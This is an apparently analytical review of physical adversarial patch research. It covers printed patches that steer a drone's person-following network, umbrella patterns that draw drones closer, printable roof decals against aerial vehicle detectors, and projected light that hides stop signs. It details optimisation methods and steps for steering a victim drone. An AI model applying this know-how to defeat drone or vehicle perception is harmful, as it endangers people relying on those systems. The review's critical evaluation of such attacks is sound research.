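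The starting pattern also had some effect. In the earlier paper, patches that started as one of three faces reached losses of 0.024, 0.040 and 0.052, compared with 0.053 for random noise and 0.099 for plain white. The finished patches no longer looked human. Hanfeld and colleagues conclude that starting from a face helps, but one of the three did almost no better than random noise.

### Patches on a compressed network

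The network that runs on the drone differs slightly from the one in this comparison. To fit it on the drone's small processor, Palossi and colleagues replaced 32-bit numbers with 8-bit integers, which rounds each weight to one of 128 levels. This cuts memory use to a quarter, and any change in accuracy on ordinary images was within the noise. However, small changes to many weights might still spoil the effect of an adversarial patch.

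Hanfeld and colleagues optimised single patches on each version of the network and tested all the patches on the compressed version. The table gives the average loss, with the standard deviation in brackets. In the "fixed" scheme, the patch positions were chosen at random and never changed.

| Scheme | Optimised on the full-precision network | Optimised on the compressed network |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.401 (0.286) | 0.162 (0.066) |
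| Joint | 0.052 (0.004) | 0.046 (0.024) |
| Split | 0.192 (0.138) | 0.048 (0.012) |
| Hybrid | 0.053 (0.039) | 0.051 (0.015) |

The best joint patch shifted the network's estimate to within about 5 centimetres of the target. Its loss was 0.046, compared with 0.401 for the fixed patch from the full-precision network, but the two patches differ in both position and network. Optimising the position alone reduced the loss to 0.052. Switching to the compressed network then reduced it by another 0.006, which Hanfeld and colleagues describe as a 12% improvement. That difference is much smaller than the standard deviation of 0.024, so it could be due to chance.

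Compression mattered more for the other patches. Optimising on the compressed network cut the loss by 60% for fixed patches and by 75% for split ones. So an optimised position does not reliably protect a patch against compression, and an attacker has good reason to optimise on the compressed network, since that is the one that will run in flight. The fixed scheme is also a weak baseline, because each patch kept its initial random position. Choosing the best of 20 random positions would have been a fairer comparison.

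Results on image classifiers vary just as much. In *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2024) made patches on 32-bit networks and tested them on compressed versions. Compression to 8 bits lowered the attack success rate from 87.2% to 83.7% on one network with the small images of CIFAR-10, and from 89.1% to 60.1% on another with ImageNet. On patched images, the gradients of the full-precision and 8-bit networks had a cosine similarity of only 0.28, where 1 would mean the same direction. Following one network's gradient is therefore a rather poor way to fool the other, although many patches still work.

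### Steering a drone in flight

For the flights, Hanfeld and colleagues optimised two patches for five targets. The attacker then controls the victim as follows:

1. For each target, calculate where the victim would fly if its network gave exactly that false estimate.
2. Choose the target that would bring the victim closest to the intended path, along with the patch assigned to it.
3. Use the optimised scale and shift, together with the calibration of the victim's camera, to work out where the attacking drone must hover.
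4. Fly there and turn so that the chosen patch faces the camera.

The attacker needs the network's weights, the camera's calibration and the victim's current position. The intended path was a smooth curve that moved up to half a metre to either side at a constant height and distance. The researchers measured how far the victim was from its intended position on this path.

| In view of the victim | Mean distance from the intended path | Standard deviation |
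|---|---|---|
| Person only, no attack | 0.57 m | 0.25 m |
| Attacker only | 0.47 m | 0.24 m |
| Attacker and person | 0.34 m | 0.22 m |

The attack worked best with a person in view, even though the person should have competed with the patch. Hanfeld and colleagues explain that the person drew the victim away in the second half of that experiment, but happened to walk a route that brought the victim closer to the intended path. They attribute the high errors overall to drag from the patch, which kept the attacking drone from flying fast.

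The averages are weak evidence of steering. If the path was a sine wave, a drone hovering at its midpoint would have been 0.32 metres from its intended place on average, slightly better than the best result in the table. The no-attack figure of 0.57 metres also depends on where the person walked, so a different route could have raised or lowered it. The improvement of 0.10 metres with the attacker alone is small compared with the spread, and the number of repeated flights is not given for any condition.

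The victim could not have followed any path very precisely, even under a perfect attack. In Palossi and colleagues' tests of ordinary person-following, the median position error was 0.41 metres with their most accurate network, and 0.26 metres when a motion-capture system supplied the person's exact position. Those tests used a different route and reported the median error instead of the mean, so the comparison is rough, but errors of 0.34 to 0.47 metres seem normal for such a small drone.

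The flights support the more modest claim that a printed patch can influence a moving drone and distract it from a real person for part of a flight. They don't establish the "full control" that Hanfeld and colleagues say an attacker could gain. To show full control, the attacker would have to steer the victim along several paths much wider than its normal error. The test would also need a control flight with a plain sheet of the same size, because the victim might react to any large object in front of its camera.

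The flights also do not measure the digital-to-physical gap. The simulated loss of about 5 centimetres is an error in the network's estimate, whereas the flight figures also include the movement of both drones. Comparing the network's estimates during the flights with the chosen targets would have given a better measure.

### A pattern that works as the drone approaches

Later physical tests covered more drones but did not search for a position. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed patterns on an umbrella that the person being followed points at the drone. The drone's tracking model draws a box around the person, and the drone moves forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. A pattern that shrinks the box therefore makes the drone fly closer.

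Suppose the umbrella is as wide as the person and the drone starts 12 metres away. If the tracker locks on to a part of the pattern half as wide as the umbrella, the drone approaches until that part looks as wide as the person did, at 6 metres. In general, the final distance is

d = λ · r · d₀

where d₀ is the starting distance, r is the width of the box relative to the umbrella, and λ is the width of the umbrella relative to the person. If r stays at 0.5, the drone stops at 6 metres. To bring it closer, the box has to keep shrinking relative to the umbrella as more detail comes into view. Xie and colleagues therefore simulated the approach and optimised each pattern over a series of decreasing distances, along with random changes in angle, light and colour. The scale changes here as a result of the attack, whereas Hanfeld and colleagues optimised it.

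Digital tests on four tracking models used a score that averages success over several limits on the box's area and the tracker's confidence. Patterns optimised over the whole approach scored 53.6%, against 33.9% for patterns optimised without it and 36.0% for a printed photograph of the person. The paper somewhat overstates how much closer the drone would come at a given score, because it treats a box with half the umbrella's area as enough to halve the distance. Such a box is still 71% as wide, so by the formula the drone would stop at 71% of its starting distance.

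The simulated approach had a clear effect in a physical test with full access to the tracking models. For two models, patterns optimised with it brought the drone to within half a metre from all seven starting distances, while patterns optimised without it never did. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone forwards until the box returned to its original size, instead of letting it fly. The paper also reports 100% success at bringing the drone within 9 metres, but the starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 metres, so some trials met this limit before the attack began.

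Xie and colleagues then flew three consumer drones ten times each, without access to their software. One drone started 12 metres away and came within 9 metres in six flights and within 6 metres in three. The other two normally follow at about 2 metres, and they came within half a metre in six and eight flights respectively. The only printed umbrella that worked on these drones had a pattern that looked like a standing person and was optimised without the simulated approach. Patterns optimised without the approach also transferred better between the four tracking models, with an average score of 13.1% against 4.0% for those optimised over it.

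The successful umbrella may have worked largely because it showed a small human figure, which a tracker could mistake for a person further away. The consumer-drone tests did not include a plain umbrella or one with an ordinary photograph of a person, so it is unclear how much the optimisation contributed.

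## Printed patches on vehicles seen from the air

A drone's camera may be so far from a car that a patch on the roof covers only a few dozen pixels. Fine detail blurs away at that distance, and printing also changes the patch's colours. Researchers usually optimise the patch first and deal with these problems later, if at all. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) accounted for printing and distance during optimisation. Their printed patch used only colours that their printer could produce, and its detail was coarse enough for an overhead camera to make out.

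Most of the tests used rendered images of a simulated city. The researchers optimised patches on seven vehicles and tested them on 2,534 views of three others, a box truck and two pickups. For the main comparison, the attacker had the gradients of the small segmentation model SegFormer-B0 and the detector RetinaNet. The researchers also tested whether the patches transferred to nine other models.

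### Limits on colour, size and detail

A printer's gamut is the range of colours it can produce, which includes only some of those a screen can display. A flat sticker has to fit on a single panel, so the vehicle also limits the patch's size. An attacker could easily paste a square across a pickup's cab, the gap behind it and the cargo bed in a digital image, but could not attach that patch to the real truck.

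Distance limits the detail. Call one pixel of the pattern a texel, to distinguish it from a pixel of the photograph. If the pattern has R texels along a side of s metres, and each image pixel covers g metres on the ground, then the number of texels across one image pixel is

ρ = R · g / s

A 2-metre patch that is 256 texels across, seen at 0.056 metres per pixel, has 256 × 0.056 / 2 ≈ 7.2 texels to a pixel in each direction. Each image pixel averages a block of about 7 by 7 texels, and the patch is about 36 pixels wide. Stripes much narrower than 7 texels (5.6 centimetres) would merge into a flat colour. The simulated camera has this resolution at a height of about 40 metres. At 60 metres, the same patch would have nearly 11 texels to a pixel.

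### Projection onto printable patterns

In ordinary PGD, projection clips each value to between 0 and 1. Here the allowed set is much smaller. The projection blurs out detail that the camera could not resolve and replaces each colour with the nearest one on a list of inks. At the strictest of five levels, it also ties the pattern to a reference design of an ordinary cargo marking, which leaves 1,386 values to optimise instead of 196,608. The placement step enforces the size limit by drawing the patch at a fixed width in metres.

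Snapping to the nearest ink has no useful gradient, for much the same reason that position has none: after a tiny change in colour, the nearest ink is usually still the same one. Shrestha and colleagues passed the gradient through this step as if it changed nothing. They also added a penalty that takes several inks into account:

−β · log( sum over inks k of e^(−d_k/β) )

where d_k is the distance from the texel's colour to ink k, and β is 0.25. Suppose three inks lie at distances of 3.0, 3.2 and 8.0. The first gets 69% of the pull on the colour, the second 31% and the third practically none. A texel can therefore still move towards the second-nearest ink if that helps the attack.

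Passing the gradient straight through can fail badly. In a separate white-box attack on a model built on the Swin transformer, the loss rose during optimisation, and the finished patch succeeded in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% for the unoptimised cargo marking. The model looked almost immune, but after the researchers changed the loss and gave every region of the pattern a separate score for each ink, the success rate rose to 5.9%.

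After projection, a simulated print chain alters the pattern again. The full composition is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ C(T(Π(p)))

where Π is the projection, T warps the patch onto the roof and C is the print chain. C restricts the colours to the inks and randomly varies how the material reflects light, how glossy it is and how the scene is lit. Each optimisation step uses a new random draw, so this extends EOT to the printing process.

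### One printer's colours

The usual list of inks is an evenly spaced grid of screen colours, which no printer reproduces exactly. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 such colours, scanned it and compared each printed colour with the one requested. They measured the errors on the CIEDE2000 scale, a standard measure of how different two colours look, on which 1 is roughly the smallest difference a person can notice. The median error was 14.4, and one colour in twenty was off by more than 24.9.

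An error of 14.4 is obvious at a glance, about the difference between two mid-greys with pixel values of 0.40 and 0.54. By the thresholds in *Harmonizing color measurements in dentistry using translucent tooth-colored materials*, half of observers notice a difference of 0.8, half still accept one of 1.8, and anything above 5.4 is an extreme mismatch.

The colours also came out much duller. Their mean chroma, a measure of how far a colour is from grey, fell from 60.1 to 32.7. *Breaking the Illusion* similarly found that a printed patch was less saturated in a photograph than in the digital original. However, the chart measures the combined effect of the printer and scanner, and a drone's camera would add further colour errors.

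### Two patches that differ only in their colours

To isolate the effect of the gamut, Shrestha and colleagues optimised two patches with the same 17 recorded settings but different ink lists, one from the evenly spaced grid and the other from the printed chart. The typical colour in the grid patch was 8.0 from the nearest printable colour, while the typical colour in the chart patch was exactly printable.

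They repeated both optimisations from three random seeds. The table gives average attack success rates in per cent, along with the rate for the unoptimised cargo marking at the same size. The last column shows whether the three results for one ink list overlapped with the three for the other. The first six models segment an image into a fixed set of classes. CLIPSeg segments whatever a text prompt describes, and the last four models are detectors.

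| Model | Unoptimised marking | Grid colours | Printer's colours | Difference | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 17.3 | 65.5 | 77.5 | +12.0 | No |
| FCN-R50 | 1.2 | 18.7 | 21.3 | +2.5 | Yes |
| SegFormer-B0 (gradients) | 0.1 | 10.6 | 14.7 | +4.1 | No |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | 1.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | +1.0 | Yes |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | 0.3 | 3.7 | 3.5 | −0.3 | Yes |
| SegFormer-B2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 | +0.5 | No |
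| CLIPSeg, "a car" | 32.6 | 55.3 | 43.4 | −12.0 | No |
| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | 37.0 | 53.6 | 41.4 | −12.2 | No |
| RetinaNet (gradients) | 3.4 | 5.4 | 5.1 | −0.2 | Yes |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.1 | 3.4 | 2.7 | −0.7 | Barely separate |
| FCOS | 4.9 | 6.6 | 5.6 | −1.0 | No |
| YOLOv8n | 3.7 | 6.2 | 4.4 | −1.8 | No |

The printer's colours clearly helped against three of the six fixed-class segmentation models and clearly hurt against CLIPSeg and two of the detectors. After the first run, before the repeats, they had seemed better on all six fixed-class models.

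Each list has only three runs. If the colours made no difference, the two sets of results would separate completely by chance one time in ten, or on about one of the twelve rows. Separation on seven or eight rows is more than chance would usually produce, but the rows are not independent because they all test the same six patches. The largest gain comes from an unusual model, DeepLabv3-R101, which found the vehicle in only 27% of the clean images, so its rates describe only those views.

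Both patches were already under the strictest printability constraints, so these results don't show that making a patch printable strengthens it. The constraints reduce the attack's success. With a smaller, 1.2-metre patch, success on SegFormer-B0 fell from 4.2% with unconstrained pixels to 0.1% at the strictest level.

### Testing the obvious explanations

The printer's palette has duller colours than the grid's and a different number of them. A restricted palette might also keep the optimiser from adding details that the camera will lose anyway. Shrestha and colleagues tested this on SegFormer-B0 with eleven more patches, changing one property of the palette at a time.

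| What varied | Palettes | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean chroma, with eight inks | 16.4, 32.8, 47.7, 58.6 | 10.3, 15.1, 14.6, 14.2 |
| Number of inks, with similar chroma | 3, 5, 8, 16, 32 | 11.0, 11.9, 15.1, 10.7, 12.6 |
| Hues, with the other properties about equal | Three random sets | 3.5, 11.3, 13.6 |

The 15.1% in the first two rows comes from the same palette, the eight colours that stood for the printer's gamut. Repeating an optimisation with a new seed typically changed the result by about 1.8 points. Palettes about as colourful as the grid did as well as the printer's, so the printer palette's dullness does not explain its advantage. Results showed no trend with the number of inks. Hue mattered most, and results varied by about ten points between palettes that were otherwise alike.

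The researchers conclude that the particular colours a printer reproduces are what matters, but do not explain why. In their results, the palettes of 3, 5, 16 and 32 inks also came from the printed chart, yet scored 10.7% to 12.6%, close to the grid's average of 10.6%. The advantage may therefore come from one set of eight colours that happened to work well, more than from the printer. Testing many random palettes, each with several seeds, would settle this.

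### What any object on the roof does

The results for the unoptimised marking are needed to interpret those for the patches. In the first pair of runs, the patches defeated the four detectors in 2.9% to 6.8% of cases, and the marking alone did so in 1.1% to 4.9%. On FCOS, the patch in the printer's colours succeeded in 5.3% of cases and the marking in 4.9%, so the pattern contributed almost nothing. The marking's success rate was more than half the patch's on three detectors and about a third on Faster R-CNN.

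No detector's net attack success exceeded 2.6 percentage points in those runs, though one later run on Faster R-CNN reached about 2.9. Access to gradients hardly helped. The attacker had optimised directly against RetinaNet, but net success against it was still below 2 points with either ink list.

Net success also depends on which object serves as the control. On SegFormer-B0, the patch in the printer's colours succeeded in 12.7% of cases in the first run, compared with 0.1% for the cargo marking and 8.2% for a plain grey square of the same size. Both are fair unoptimised controls, but the patch's net success is 12.6 percentage points measured against the marking and only 4.5 against the square, almost a threefold difference.

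An object on the roof can even help the model. SegFormer-B0 often missed much of the box truck's large, featureless body. A grey square on the roof improved the match between the predicted and true outlines in 96% of these views, and the cargo marking in 98%. The adversarial patch also improved the match, but by slightly less than the marking did.

Most of the damage to the segmentation happened directly under the patch. SegFormer-B0 lost 11.1% of the vehicle's visible pixels there and only 1.9% elsewhere. The researchers optimised a separate patch for each of 24 images to test whether the attack could do more. Even under the printing constraints, these patches removed 26.2% of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch and succeeded every time. On the same images, the universal patch removed 3.0% and succeeded in 41.7% of cases. Much of the universal patch's weakness therefore comes from requiring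 one pattern to work on every vehicle and from every view.

### No successes in 21 trials

For the physical test, Shrestha and colleagues used two die-cast model vehicles. A model at a tenth of full scale, photographed from a tenth of the distance, covers the same number of pixels as the real vehicle. They photographed the models from above in 24 pairs, with and without the printed patch, and 21 of the pairs corresponded to heights within the simulated range. In those 21 pairs, RetinaNet found the vehicle in every photograph, with or without the patch.

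Zero successes do not prove a success rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 21, this gives a bound of 13.3%. The researchers compare it with a simulated rate of 12.1% for views from nearly overhead. Because 12.1% is below the bound, the test did not detect transfer to the physical world or establish a digital-to-physical gap. A patch with a true success rate of 12.1% would fail 21 times in a row about 7% of the time.

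The evidence is weaker than the bound suggests. The 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions, and photographs from the same position are not independent. Counting each position as one trial would raise the bound to about 35%. The paper also does not break down the 12.1%, and its simulated success rate for RetinaNet over all views is 5.1%. At that rate, 21 failures in a row would happen a third of the time even if printing did not weaken the patch.

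The physical test also had to use object detectors, the kind of model on which the patch was weakest, because SegFormer-B0 outlined the vehicle well enough in only 5 of the 24 clean photographs, too few to measure an attack on segmentation. The one physical success against RetinaNet came at the closest distance, which was outside the simulated range, so the researchers reported it but excluded it from the bound.

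### Other printed patches under aerial cameras

Earlier tests with real cars gave conflicting results. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, found that printed patches greatly lowered a detector's confidence. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, found no video frame in which their patches worked.

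| Study | Where the patches were | Camera height | Images used for optimisation | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | On and around three cars | 40 and 60 m | Photographs of the same two places | Objectness 25% to 80% lower |
| Hartnett and colleagues | On a car and on the ground | Mostly 122 m | Existing aerial and satellite images | No effect in any frame |
| Shrestha and colleagues | On two die-cast models | Equivalent to 21 to 49 m | Rendered vehicles | No successes in 21 pairs |

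The studies used different measures. Du and colleagues divided a car's average objectness score with the patch by its average score without it, and their ratios ranged from 0.197 to 0.748. If a car normally scores 0.95 and the detector's threshold is 0.5, a ratio of 0.25 means a score of 0.24 and the car goes undetected, while a ratio of 0.75 means a score of 0.71 and the car is still detected. An attack can therefore lower average confidence a lot and still fail to hide some cars.

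They filmed a street from the tenth floor of a building and a car park from a drone. They used random patterns as a control in their digital tests but did not print any. The next table shows their results for roof patches, converted to the share of the objectness score that remained.

| Scene | Random pattern, digital | Optimised patch, digital | Optimised patch, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, 40 m | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.20 to 0.34 |
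| Car park, 60 m | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.21 to 0.75 |

In the street, the patches seem to have lost almost none of their effect when printed. In the car park, the three printed patches left an average of 0.49, four times as much as in the digital test and the same as a random pattern pasted in software. The digital and physical averages were calculated slightly differently, and three cars are a small sample. Still, without a printed control, the car-park results are poor evidence that the optimised pattern did anything beyond covering the roof.

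Du and colleagues also laid patterned strips on the ground around the car. In software, these beat the roof patches, cutting the score to 0.19 of its original value, but they did worse when printed, leaving 0.43 for one car and 0.75 for another. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, suggest that a roof patch stays aligned with the car, while the strips depend on careful placement and a clear view of the ground. This explanation is plausible but rests on only two measurements of the printed strips.

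Woo and Lee conclude that patches transfer to the physical world, but their paper adds no independent physical evidence. The caption of its physical results table cites Du and colleagues, and all eleven ratios match theirs. Shrestha and colleagues count Woo and Lee's paper and the work of Hartnett and colleagues as two independent studies that point towards a gap, but only the second supports them.

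Woo and Lee's new digital results use mean average precision, a standard summary of how completely and accurately a detector finds objects. It fell from 56.2% without patches to 20.0% with a random pattern on each roof, and to 6.0% with an optimised one. Covering the roof therefore explains most of the fall.

Woo and Lee, like Du and colleagues, report that simulating snow, rain and fog during optimisation makes patches weaker, as measured by objectness. But in Woo and Lee's tests, patches optimised with simulated weather lowered average precision more than those optimised without it in all three layouts, whether or not the test images included weather.

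### Size in the image

Hartnett and colleagues printed patches that had worked in digital tests. On one set of drone images, average precision was 71% with a random pattern and 14% with a small optimised patch. They attached 1.2-metre prints to a car, laid others along its route and filmed 22 drone videos in the desert. The prints did not suppress detection of the car or cause the false detections that the same patches had caused digitally.

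The printed patches failed once the camera was far away. Patches pasted digitally into the desert images still worked, so the new background did not cause the failure. The colour change from printing had not destroyed the effect either, since the prints caused many false detections when the researchers photographed them close up with a phone.

A mismatch in scale is a likely reason. In one set of training images, each pixel covered 0.3 metres, so a patch 160 pixels wide represented a square 48 metres across. That is about forty times the width of the print, which fitted on a car roof. In one digital example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its original width was enough to remove its effect.

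The texel formula gives a rough idea of what reached the drone's camera. If that camera had the same field of view as the one simulated by Shrestha and colleagues, a 1.2-metre print seen from 122 metres would have been about 11 pixels wide, and each pixel would have averaged about 15 of the original 160 texels across its width. Hartnett and colleagues used EOT for only one patch, varying its size between half and double. This made no noticeable difference, but the range was far too narrow to cover a reduction from 160 texels to 11 pixels.

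Du and colleagues avoided this mismatch by optimising their patches at roughly the right physical size, on photographs of the places where they would later film, with random changes of scale, rotation and light. Their patches had to work in a much narrower range of conditions, which probably helped for the same reason that the image-specific patches did so well in simulation. An attacker who knows the place and the camera's height could prepare in the same way, but the results provide little evidence about a patch that has to work anywhere.

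Height may account for much of the remaining disagreement. In the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, with the camera nearly overhead, the success rate against SegFormer-B0 was 69.1% below 30 metres, 18.2% between 30 and 40 metres, and 3.6% above 50 metres. *EVD4UAV* (2024), a benchmark of digital patches on drone images, also found that smaller patches were generally weaker, especially from higher up. A fairly strong effect at 40 metres, a doubtful one at 60 and none at 122 would fit this pattern, although the three studies attacked different models and used different cameras.

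## Patches projected with light

A projected patch adds light to a surface instead of covering its colour as a printed patch does, so the surface still affects the result. A projector can brighten a red sign or shift its colour, but it can't make the sign darker than it already looks in the ambient light. Printers also have a limited range of colours, but a projector's range changes with the object, the ambient light and the distance.

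An attacker who projects a pattern never has to touch the object and can switch the pattern off or replace it immediately. The attacker can also optimise the pattern on the real object by projecting and photographing hundreds of versions, which would be impractical with prints.

### The colours a projector can reach

Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, model the colour that the camera records at each pixel as

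g = V · M(f) + b

where f holds the red, green and blue values sent to the projector, M is the projector's brightness curve, V is a 3 by 3 matrix that describes how the surface and camera mix the colours, and b is the ambient light that the surface reflects. V and b differ from pixel to pixel.

If a single colour follows g = 0.5f + 0.2, where f is the projector value and g is the value the camera records, then g can only run from 0.2 to 0.7, because f can only run from 0 to 1. A PGD step that sets g to 0.9 would require f = 1.4. Gnanasambandam and colleagues therefore convert each value from PGD into a projector value, clip it to between 0 and 1, and convert it back, which gives 0.7. Similarly, a value of 0.1 would require f = −0.2 and becomes 0.2. When V mixes the colours, the result is not always the nearest achievable colour, so this method differs slightly from projection in the strict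 sense.

They used this form of PGD for 64 targeted attacks on real objects, and 31 succeeded. All 16 attacks on a cardigan worked, compared with 8 of 16 on a ball, 4 on a mug and 3 on a teddy bear. They attribute the differences to how the surfaces respond to light. In another test, on a book, their method succeeded for 10 of 15 target classes, compared with 3 for an earlier method that applied the same colour correction to the whole image.

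### SLAP: learning the colours from samples

Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *SLAP*, did not use an equation for the projector and surface. They trained a small neural network to predict the recorded colour from the surface's colour and the projected colour. To collect training data, they did the following:

1. Photograph the stop sign without projection.
2. Project 27 plain colours onto it one after another (three levels each of red, green and blue), with a pause after each so that the camera can readjust.
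3. Take the median of ten frames for each colour, to remove camera noise.
4. Group the sign's pixels by their original colour and average the recorded result in each group.

The trained network had an error of less than 1% per colour channel. It learned different colour ranges for the red and white parts of the sign, with more blue tones available on the white parts.

The colour network is differentiable, so the attacker can follow the gradient from the detector's output back to the projected image. Lovisotto and colleagues divided that image into 25 by 25 cells of uniform colour. At each step, they passed it through the colour network, pasted the resulting sign into road scenes and adjusted the image to lower the detector's "stop sign" score. They used EOT over brightness, perspective, rotation and size, and added penalties for total variation and for large changes to the sign. To keep each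 value between 0 and 1 without clipping, they wrote it as tanh(z)/2 + 0.5 and optimised z with Adam.

The indoor tests of the attack used a real sign, filmed from 1 to 12 metres away at angles of up to 30 degrees. The table shows the percentage of video frames in which each network failed to recognise the sign. YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN are object detectors, while GTSRB-CNN and LISA-CNN classify cropped traffic signs. The second column is the ratio of the most to the least light that could fall on the sign. The projector could add about 800 lux of white light, so at 120 lux of ambient light the ratio is (120 + 800) / 120 = 7.7.

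| Ambient light (lux) | Light ratio | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | GTSRB-CNN | LISA-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 7.7 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 180 | 5.4 | 99.9 | 91.0 | 85.7 | 100.0 |
| 300 | 3.7 | 96.5 | 14.0 | 48.0 | 100.0 |
| 440 | 2.8 | 49.5 | 3.3 | 43.7 | 97.4 |
| 600 | 2.3 | 17.8 | 0.4 | 7.2 | 57.5 |

The lecture theatre's normal lighting was 180 lux, and sunset on a clear day gives about 400 lux. On a sunny day, at about 18,000 lux, the ratio would be 1.04, so this projector would have almost no effect. Another table in the same paper gives failure rates up to 13 points higher for the two classifiers, but those rates also fall as the light increases.

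Lovisotto and colleagues did not project plain light or a random pattern, so net attack success is unknown. They did test each network with the patterns optimised for the others, which provides a rough control. At 120 lux, GTSRB-CNN failed in 99.9% of frames with its own pattern and in at most 6.8% with any of the others, so the particular pattern was essential. At 440 lux, it failed in 43.7% of frames with its own pattern, barely more than with the patterns made for YOLOv3 (40.3%) and Mask R-CNN (41.1%). At 600 lux, it failed in 32.5% of frames with the YOLOv3 pattern and 7.2% with its own. In brighter light, many of this network's failures therefore probably had little to do with the optimisation.

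The indoor patterns also worked when the sign was filmed from a moving car. Shortly before sunset, at about 120 lux, the researchers drove towards the sign at 10 to 15 kilometres an hour and filmed it with a phone from 18 metres away until they were 7 metres away. Both classifiers failed in every frame, and the two detectors failed in over 77% of frames. The researchers ran research networks on the video and did not test a commercial car's own sign recognition.

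At 120 lux, adversarial training cut the attack's success from 100% to 0.06% on LISA-CNN and from 99.96% to 20.2% on GTSRB-CNN, but these figures don't show how much the adversarial examples helped. Lovisotto and colleagues also retrained both classifiers without adversarial examples, and none of the projections fooled those versions at any light level tested. The patterns had been optimised for the original networks, and changing the weights was enough to defeat them. Measuring what adversarial training adds would require optimising new patterns against the retrained networks.

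### Getting a gradient through the room

SLAP still optimises the pattern on a computer. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, moved the optimisation to the physical scene with a framework called PAPLA. It repeats three steps:

1. Project the current pattern onto the object.
2. Photograph the scene.
3. Run the detector on the photograph and update the pattern with an existing digital attack.

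Updating the projected pattern is difficult because the attacker needs to know how each of its pixels affects the detector, and backpropagation shows this only for the pixels of the photograph. A projector, a surface and a camera turn the pattern into the photograph, and a computer can't differentiate through that physical process.

The attacker could in principle measure the missing gradient by changing one projected value at a time, but this would be very slow. According to Huang and Ling (2020), in *SPAA*, a colour pattern of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, each needing its own projection and photograph. Their set-up took 500 photographs in three minutes, so a single gradient step would take almost 20 hours. They instead trained a neural network on those 500 photographs to predict what the camera would see, and computed gradients through the network. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025),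 in *CAPAA*, also keep the real projector and camera out of the optimisation for this reason.

Biton and colleagues do not explain how PAPLA solves this problem. PAPLA reuses attacks written for digital patches, so it most likely takes the gradient at the patch's location in the photograph and applies it directly to the projected pattern. Shrestha and colleagues took a similar shortcut when they passed gradients through the choice of printer ink.

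The equation for g shows when the shortcut works. If the surface and camera do not mix colours, raising a projected value always raises the same value in the photograph. The shortcut then gets the size of the gradient wrong but the sign right, which is all that a signed PGD step needs. Mixing can reverse the sign. Suppose that a unit of projected red raises the camera's red value by 0.8 and its green value by 0.3, and that the gradients of the loss for those two values are 0.1 and −0.6. The true gradient for projected red is

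0.8 × 0.1 + 0.3 × (−0.6) = −0.10

but the shortcut uses 0.1 and moves the red value the wrong way. The next photograph at least shows the real effect of the step, so an attacker can keep the best pattern found so far.

Projected patterns can also be optimized without gradients. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) used an evolutionary search to attack networks that estimate distances from a single picture. In each round, they projected 31 random patterns, compared the resulting depth estimates and sampled the next patterns near the best ones. One attack took 800 rounds, or 24,800 projections.

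### Why Biton and colleagues moved the optimisation

They used projected light because of a test of ordinary printed patches. They optimised the patches digitally for five objects, using one attack on YOLOv3 and another on Faster R-CNN, and photographed the objects from half a metre away.

| | Mean confidence, YOLOv3 | Mean confidence, Faster R-CNN | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
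| Patch pasted digitally | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Same patch printed | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The digital patches lowered mean confidence by 0.31 and the printed ones by 0.07, so printing removed about three quarters of the effect. Even the digital patches were fairly weak, since a mean confidence of 0.66 would leave many objects detected. The researchers used a software library's default settings and describe no correction for the printer's colours, so a more careful printed attack might have kept more of the effect.

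They blame the printer and camera noise, and report that 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital patches and photographs of the printed ones. But 78.26% also differed between photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart. Both figures count pixels that changed by as little as one level out of 255, so they show little about the effect of printing. The largest change in any pixel is more informative. It averaged 221 levels between the digital and printed patches and 75 between successive photographs. Printing therefore changed some colours a great deal, although a slight misalignment of a detailed pattern would also produce large differences.

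### Projected patches against stickers

In the main comparison, Biton and colleagues optimised patches for YOLOv3 either digitally, to be printed as stickers, or by projecting them in the scene. They used a 33-centimetre model car and a camera with two lenses. The table gives the detector's confidence with one lens and, for the two-lens test, the higher of the two scores.

| Object | Projected, one lens | Sticker, one lens | Projected, two lenses | Sticker, two lenses |
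|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 0 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Car | 0.16 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Potted plant | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Cup | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

The projected patches clearly did better than the stickers, but Biton and colleagues both optimised and applied them differently. They never projected a digitally optimised patch, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the improvement came from optimising in the scene and how much came from using a projector. They also did not project plain light or a random pattern. A bright square might lower the detector's confidence whatever its pattern, especially if it overexposes part of the photograph.

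The researchers found that projected patches changed the photographs about four times as much as stickers did, as measured by the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. This was partly because light spilled onto the surroundings. The largest change a sticker made to any pixel was surprisingly small, averaging 49 levels, compared with 75 between photographs of an unchanged scene. A colourful sticker should stand out from camera noise, so either the stickers looked very faint or the researchers calculated the two figures differently.

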